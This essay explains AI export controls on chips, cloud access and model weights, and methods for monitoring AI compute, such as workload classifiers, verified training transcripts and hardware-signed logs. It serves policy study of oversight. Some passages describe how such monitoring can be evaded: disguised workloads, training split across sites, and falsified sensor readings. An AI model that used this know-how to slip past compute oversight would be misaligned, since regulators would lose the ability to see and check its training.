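An end-use control applies because of what the buyer will do with the item, so it is a purpose test. Even a product that isn't on an export control list can need a licence if the buyer will use it to build missiles. The best argument for such controls is that weapons programmes need many ordinary goods, and no government could list them all. But the seller, who wants the sale, has to judge the purpose of a buyer who may be in another country.

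### What the seller has to know

Export law makes end-use controls workable by basing them on what the seller knew. In American export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Sellers also may not "self-blind", which means avoiding relevant information. If they notice a red flag, such as a customer who won't say who will use the goods, they have to resolve it before shipping.

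Sellers often ask for an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states what the goods are for and promises not to pass them on. The certificate records only the buyer's stated purpose, and it doesn't excuse a seller who ignores a red flag. But if it is false, prosecutors can bring a case over the false statement without having to find out what eventually happened to the goods.

The government may also know things about a buyer that the seller doesn't. BIS can then send the seller an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that certain exports now need a licence, whatever the seller thinks of the buyer. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do, which is partly why they are quick.

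### Training models for an army

In May 2025 BIS applied these ideas to AI training. Its policy statement, BIS (2025), warned that three activities may need a licence when a company knows that someone will use the resulting model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will train models for companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes;
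- letting chips that are already abroad go to such training, since a change of use counts as a transfer;
- as an American, supporting such training in any way.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reduces the guidance to two questions. The first is whether the customer is training a model for a company based in one of these countries, which would be a red flag. The second is whether the provider, given any red flag, knows that the model has a military-intelligence or weapons use. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks the statement puts cloud providers on notice, which may allow BIS to treat them as having known about such a use.

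A data centre in Malaysia would therefore need to ask who owns its customer, whether the customer is training a model or only running one, who the model is for, and whether that user has military ties. The statement defines training by what the computer does, but the data centre will usually rely on the customer's description of the work. Companies selling to data centres have to make checks too. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a legal briefing, BIS advised them to look more closely at any site able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, since it could be used for a lot of training.

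Like other purpose tests, these questions work better for a specialised model than a general one. A model trained to recognise warships in satellite images has few civilian customers. But an intelligence agency could later use a language model trained for an online retailer to summarise intercepted messages, even if the retailer had answered every question honestly. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List even if the company broke no rule. The risk of being listed gives foreign data centres a reason to be careful, but no guidance on which customers to refuse.

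### Selling chips on conditions

BIS relies on a similar promise about military use when it licenses chips for China itself. In January 2026 it began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 there, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* lists the main conditions. An outside laboratory must test the chips before export, Nvidia must ensure there are enough for American buyers, China can receive at most half as many as American customers buy, and Chinese buyers can't use them for military purposes.

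Outsiders can check the first three conditions by testing chips and reading sales records. The fourth concerns work inside Chinese data centres, which American officials can't freely inspect. Buyers have to show "sufficient security procedures" against military use. Saif Khan, a former White House official quoted in The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, expected problems when the buyer is a cloud company, because Nvidia might not know that company's customers. Khan calculated that the rule could let about two million such chips into China, with roughly as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owned.

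Actual trade has been much smaller. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. So there is little evidence yet of whether buyers will keep the promise about military use.

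### Chips that went somewhere else

Earlier cases show how promises about the destination have failed. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly telling suppliers that servers would go only to the declared end users, in deals worth about $390 million. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or some 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. Members of the network had falsified shipping papers and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

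In both cases, prosecutors could rely on false statements to suppliers or officials, and in Texas also on the chips' specifications, without having to establish what a Chinese buyer did with the chips. Governments can change which specifications they restrict, however. A month after the Texas announcement, BIS made the H200 available to approved Chinese customers.

A case against Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, depended more on what the seller knew. In July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling its tools to a Chinese military university. The United States had put the university on the Entity List in 2015, partly because of its supercomputers, but Cadence's staff in China kept selling to it under another name until 2021. According to prosecutors, a sales manager had warned colleagues not to use the university's real name in English.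 Such messages are strong evidence of knowledge, but the plea agreement came four years after the sales ended.

Because of delays like this, two senators have proposed extending the time limit for export cases from five years to ten. They say Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to the Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

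Prosecutions can't show how many chips have been diverted undetected. BIS has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. But by July it had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a think tank cited by S&P Global.

Finding the chips where they are supposed to be also doesn't show who is using them. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the company also sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. An inspector could find every chip at those sites without learning who the customers are.

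### Renting computers instead of buying them

Renting chips through the cloud appeared lawful for years, because BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export, since the user received no technology or source code. When the United States stopped selling its best chips to China, companies there could still rent them in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

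In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use as it regulates exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, when BIS issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November.

Under the new control described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, a company based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, which would take about ten months at half their top speed to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

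The licence mainly depends on who owns the customer and how much computing power it can use, although BIS calls this an end-use control. A seller now has to get the data centre's records of its customers' owners, rather than guess whether a Chinese company's model will end up with the army. A data centre's refusal to provide those records is a red flag. Shell companies can hide ownership, but ownership is easier to investigate than intentions.

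The rule also requires a licence when a data centre starts serving restricted customers years after buying its chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from the start of the rule, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Exporters must warn their buyers about this duty, which makes it harder for a data centre to claim later that it didn't know about it.

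The controls also have an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows each person. Chinese companies can rent more computing power than the limit if they use it exclusively for such a system and file a notice with BIS. The same chips could train a language model, so the exclusion depends on a stated purpose, much like the EU's exemption for models built solely for research.

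A customer might also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated data centres. The rule counts centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, which should prevent the customer from splitting one training run between them. It may not prevent the customer from running a separate project in each.

BIS may not have had the power to write this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now says that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already covered renting, which would mean the data centres were already breaking the law. A court might find it hard to hold them to an interpretation that BIS had not clearly explained.

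For some countries where it expects diversion, BIS uses list-based controls so that it doesn't have to rely on the seller's knowledge. Advanced chips now need a licence to be exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

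### Putting the weights on the list

Export law can also restrict a finished model. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the control list for the first time. The rule covered unpublished weights trained with 10^26 operations or more. It also covered weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains.

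The rule was an activity test, so the developer would not have had to judge each foreign customer's intentions. But it did not cover weights that anyone could download, which are the hardest to keep from an army. CSIS warned that countries facing limits on American technology would have an incentive to turn to open models, including Chinese ones.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the United States had no working list-based control on models.

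### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 model or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against using it to find software vulnerabilities. The government believed that someone had found a way round them, though Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

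The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter gave two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an end-use control, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The purposes of a few possible users therefore helped justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, whatever they wanted the models for. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

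Lawyers also disagreed about whether using a chatbot is an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, because a user sees only answers and never receives the weights or source code. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an engineer could reconstruct its source code with enough work. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. Rozenshtein has also suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to make a listed item, though the letter named no such items.

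On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce said in the new letter that it had assessed the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were both available again on 1 July, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish why officials had changed their minds.

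The order was easy to enforce, since Anthropic complied at once, but it is a poor example of a purpose test because it didn't distinguish between users. The later exemption did distinguish between them, by approving particular organisations in advance, much as the UK plans to authorise testers. Both letters applied only to Anthropic. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department to ask whether any general control would go through public comment and interagency review, as the 2018 Act requires. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

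### China's draft list

China is proposing to control models too, but it defines an export much more narrowly. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

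- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or number of calls from users.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but four had reached the second. The third test is the hardest to apply, because the draft doesn't name a ranking and existing rankings often differ. A developer could need a licence because a rival's model had dropped in the ranking.

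The draft also contains purpose tests. It would ban exports of advanced AI agents for use in highly sensitive areas such as the military, core government work and critical infrastructure, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to check a product's technical measurements, actual functions and designed use rather than rely on product names or internal labels. This is close to a test of objective purpose.

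For most models, though, the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The commerce ministry's answers, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), work through the common ways of supplying a model:

| How foreigners get the model | US rule on weights, January 2025 (never enforced) | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
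|---|---|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| The developer installs a copy on a customer's servers abroad | Licence, with some exceptions | Licence | Licence |
| The developer runs a copy on its own cloud abroad | Licence, with some exceptions | Licence | Licence, which may be automatic |
| The developer publishes the weights | No licence | Unclear, as the regulations exempt published software | Automatic licence |

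The Chinese approach is easier to apply than the American letter, because a developer knows when it has sent weights to a foreign server but may not know the nationality of someone using its website. However, the ministry justifies the controls partly by the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, and a foreign attacker could use a restricted model through its website without anyone exporting the model. The ministry's exclusion mentions only restricted models, so it is less clear how the rules treat technology on the prohibited list.

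Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any listed technology in advance and state the user and end use, even though the list is still a draft. Companies decide for themselves whether they have to register. Once the weights are on a foreign customer's servers, the ministry will have little more than the company's declaration to rely on.

The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, and that anyone can use published weights for any purpose.

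## What monitoring of computers can show

Export officials rely on buyers' declarations largely because they can't see what a chip does after the sale. Researchers have proposed several ways to monitor chips, some of which need only a visit or an electricity meter, while others need hardware that nobody has built yet. Most of these methods can establish what the computers did, but very few provide evidence of why.

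### Counting chips and hours

The simplest check is to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which governments report where their AI chips are. Inspectors would then visit, compare a random sample with what was reported, and perhaps leave cameras so that nobody moves the chips. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

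Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could reply from a different machine.

A count of a company's chips puts an upper limit on its activity. A thousand H100s running at full rated speed for a year would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. A company with no other chips could not reach California's threshold of 10^26 in that time, though it could reach the EU's 10^25 in about four months. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about purpose from the count, except perhaps in unusual cases, such as a hospital with 20,000 AI chips.

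Cloud companies already keep more detailed records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies log which hardware each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it, and that a customer can hardly falsify those logs. Multiplying the hours by the speed of the chips gives the customer's "compute budget", the most computation it could have used on any one project. The billing records don't show whether the customer trained one large model or fifty small ones. They include the customer's name and payment details, which may hint at a purpose if the customer is, say, a weapons manufacturer.

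### Power and network traffic

In a large training run, thousands of chips work through a batch of examples, pause to exchange their results, and start again. The cycle repeats about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain on power networks, explains that a training run keeps its chips near full power for days or months, and that the load can drop towards a quarter of that within seconds when many chips go idle. Power demand varies irregularly when a model is answering customers.

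Network traffic also differs between training and serving customers. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large adjustments to its weights constantly, while chips that serve customers mostly send out text. For a model with 70 billion weights, one adjustment to all of them takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. That is about 3.5 million times the size of a 10,000-token answer, which takes up roughly 40 kilobytes.

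Scher and Thiergart suggest building data centres whose chips can serve customers but cannot efficiently join a large training run. An operator could connect the chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside, which could still carry answers to customers. An inspector would then only have to check the cables, whatever the owner said the chips were for.

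### Guessing the job from the signals

Where the same chips can both train and run models, an observer has to infer which they are doing. Workload classification uses hardware or network signals to tell whether computers are training a model, running one or doing something else.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' computing jobs on behalf of regulators. A company would train a classifier on signals recorded from known jobs on its own machines, and ask its largest customers to declare what they were running. It would then investigate any mismatches between the declarations and the classifier's results. Signs of a large training run would include tens of thousands of chips, steady use and little internet traffic.

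Earlier researchers, using an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, had distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to real data centres, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under standardised conditions. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

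Newer studies have done better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a sensor clamped around the power cables of a single H200 chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the power supply to a whole site.

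| Study | Signal | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use | 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of running a model, 185 of other work | 98.2% accuracy; missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current, sampled ten million times a second | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs | 97% accuracy at separating training, running a model and other work |
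| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of the whole site, sampled at least twice a second | Simulated five-minute recordings | Detected at least 96% of training, with 1% false alarms |

These figures overstate how well the method would work in daily use. Rahman and Tajdari classified 30 seconds of readings at a time. A day has 2,880 such periods, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, a chip that never trained anything would trigger about 90 alarms a day. Violations are also likely to be rare, in which case most flags will be false, as with audits of research claims.

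A monitor can reduce false alarms by combining many periods before it raises an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues did this over simulated days and got three false alarms in 2,000 days without a large training run. Combining periods helps with random errors, but not with an innocent program that resembles training every time it runs. Their method detects a regular rhythm, and they warn that some other jobs have one, including large batches of evaluations. A monitor might therefore mistake a safety test for a training run.

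A customer may also disguise its work, and Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs.

The chips' owner could also falsify their readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-proof measurement, signed data and protected monitoring software. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor would belong to the inspector, which avoids this problem, but someone would have to install it and probably guard it. They also tested only one chip, whereas a data centre may have 100,000. A meter on the site's supply is easier to install, but Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried their method on measurements from a real site.

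None of these signals includes the weights, the training data or the code. Rahman and Tajdari rightly present this as an advantage, because companies are more likely to accept monitoring that doesn't expose their secrets. But an inspector would look for clues to purpose in the training data and code. For the fine-tuned security model, the best possible classifier would label the workload "training" whether the company was running a safety test or building a weapon.

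### Checking a declared training run

To learn more, an inspector needs the developer's records and a way to confirm that they are true. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
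3. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer matches each snapshot to a transcript.
4. The inspectors and the developer securely verify that training according to the transcript would have produced the snapshot.

Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, so that a developer couldn't keep some out of the sample.

The sample can be small. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one with a snapshot that matches no permitted run, provided that each chip used in the forbidden run saved a snapshot during it. The same arithmetic applies if they repeat randomly chosen parts of a long transcript to see whether 1% of it is false.

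With a verified transcript, inspectors could establish the total computation, the share of training done by reinforcement learning and whether the data included code for exploiting software flaws. They could also test the finished model. This is the closest any technical method comes to showing purpose, but it still falls short. Shavit writes that there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime, because the hardware is the same and only the code and data might differ. Even the data may not reveal the purpose, as with the fine-tuned security model.

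Shavit compares the problem to uranium, which the same centrifuges can enrich for a power station or for a bomb. Inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Tests of a model's abilities are a rough substitute for that measurement, but an honest laboratory may have set out to build a highly capable model.

### Why the checks aim at size

Scher and Thiergart chose to verify the absence of large training runs, although they would rather verify that nobody is developing dangerous AI. They did so because "it is unclear how to classify future AI development as dangerous or safe", while large runs currently seem to be a rough sign of danger.

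This objection applies even if companies are honest about their aims, because a developer cannot report that its run is dangerous if nobody has defined what counts as dangerous. A purpose test would need a list of forbidden purposes, and the obvious entries, such as building a weapon, would not cover a company that means well but loses control of its model.

The approach's weakness is that size may become a poorer sign of danger, as Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models suggest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the general problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Even if a government verified beyond doubt that a model took fewer operations than a set limit, it would still need a separate analysis to find out whether the limit made anyone safer.

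### Accounting for every hour

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check that declared work happened as described and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors subtract the verified work from the total available computing time and check whether the remainder is enough for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the operator can document 6.8 million of them. At full speed, the other 400,000 are enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, a seventh of the EU's threshold. If the gap recurred every month, the operator could train a model above the threshold in about seven months.

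Repeating a developer's work to check it is difficult because the developer doesn't want to hand over its data and the inspector doesn't want to rely on the developer's computers. As a solution, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report on how states could check each other, describes a shared data centre that both sides have inspected and that can process secrets without revealing them. The report also finds that detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons face "severe political challenges". A ban on military use, one of the most common purpose tests, would be especially hard to verify between rival states.

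*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, addresses how to check declared work and account for known data centres. It proposes recording a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster of AI chips, so that an inspector could check whether declared work was consistent with that traffic.

### Records signed by the hardware

Chips could also produce evidence themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that report how much computation they have performed, which other chips they are connected to and where they are. Each chip would sign its reports with a secret key, and a regulator could check the signatures without visiting the site.

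Some chips already have a protected area that can run agreed code without exposing the data. Scher and Thiergart think this could help verify evaluations by confirming that the model a company tested is the one it later deployed. This check would prevent a company from submitting a weaker model for testing. It would not show that the company had made the model only for testing, because the company could still sell the same weights afterwards.

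O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that work only with a current licence. A government might grant a licence for medical research, but the chip would check only that the licence was valid, so the holder could use the chip to train a chatbot unless someone also examined the work.

These methods depend on keys and sensors that a determined government can't tamper with. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, would first gather AI chips in declared sites, where inspectors could watch them or confirm they were switched off. They cite an estimate that the ideal monitoring tools would take two to five years, with less secure versions possible within months.

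### When training resembles ordinary use

Reinforcement learning would be hard to identify even with perfect sensors, because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts at problems.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each problem and the developer trains only on the best. If all the attempts are equally long, generating them takes about 20 operations per weight for every token of the chosen attempt, and training on that attempt takes about six. So 77% of the computation is the same kind the model does when it answers customers. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training can't be hidden completely, because training on a text takes three times as much computation as reading it. In this example, training adds only 30% to the computation used to generate the attempts.

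Regulators can learn little about this kind of training from the published accuracy figures. Rahman and Tajdari's list of undisguised training runs includes image classifiers, models with up to 70 billion weights and fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues cover only training in which all the chips keep to the same rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, warns that the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. It adds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive plan for governing the computation used to run models.

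Regulators can adapt activity tests to some extent. A rule could count all of a developer's computation, or it could count all computation that changes a model's weights plus the attempts that led to the change. The second version requires records of which attempts the developer used, and a power meter cannot provide those records.

Training is also hard to monitor when the work is spread across sites. If ten data centres each contribute 10^24 operations to one model, the total reaches the EU's threshold, but each operator sees only a tenth of the work. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to let groups of about 5,000 chips cooperate on a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. Heim and colleagues compare a customer who splits work among cloud companies to someone who breaks up a bank transfer to avoid a reporting limit. They suggest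 that cloud companies also watch how fast each customer is computing, because a customer using chips at the rate of a very large run deserves attention before its total reaches the threshold.

Monitoring verifies activity most reliably for a large pre-training run at one site with tracked chips. It becomes less reliable as the work gets smaller, more dispersed or more like ordinary use, as with the fine-tuned security model.

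### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's employees can see things that a power meter doesn't record, such as which team asked for a run. Since October 2026, six staff from the outside evaluator METR have had desks, company computers and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

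In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed that any of the four has made public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broadly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, but not customer data, legal advice or, usually, model designs | Selected models, code, training data, monitoring systems and documents, depending on each assessor's task |
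| Talking to employees | Encouraged | Apollo can talk to pre-approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

The most important restriction on evidence of purpose is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If an engineer said that a supposed safety test was really meant to improve a product, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions.

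OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would probably be the best record of why someone approved a run. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

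The assessors can at least study activity that outside sensors measure badly. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo will have access to training data and records of how the company intervened in training. They would therefore not have to guess from power use whether training took place.

The companies brought in these evaluators to assess risks and safeguards, not to classify projects for a regulator. A government would learn only what the evaluators published or what the law required them to hand over. Both companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't send them away.

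### Interviews, messages and whistleblowers

Governments could question employees. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three of which rely on people, namely interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. The other three are features built into chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. They consider the three that rely on people the most ready to use, because they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective for many kinds of claim.

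How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training run needs many engineers, any of whom might report it. Three people could fine-tune a copy of a model over a weekend, and if they agreed on a story, an interviewer might learn nothing. An employee may also be wrong about the purpose of a run, since engineers often don't know what senior managers plan to do with the result.

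Internal documents avoid some of these problems because people wrote them before an inspector asked. The Cadence sales manager's warning to colleagues is better evidence of knowledge than any later interview. An inspector usually needs a legal power to obtain such messages, and often a reason to suspect the company.

Hardware records can supply that reason. Suppose the company with the security model tells an inspector that it trained the copy for a three-day test and then deleted it. Signed logs might show that training continued for six weeks, or that the same weights were in use on a customer's servers a month later. The inspector would still not know what the company intended, but could show the logs to each engineer separately and ask for an explanation.
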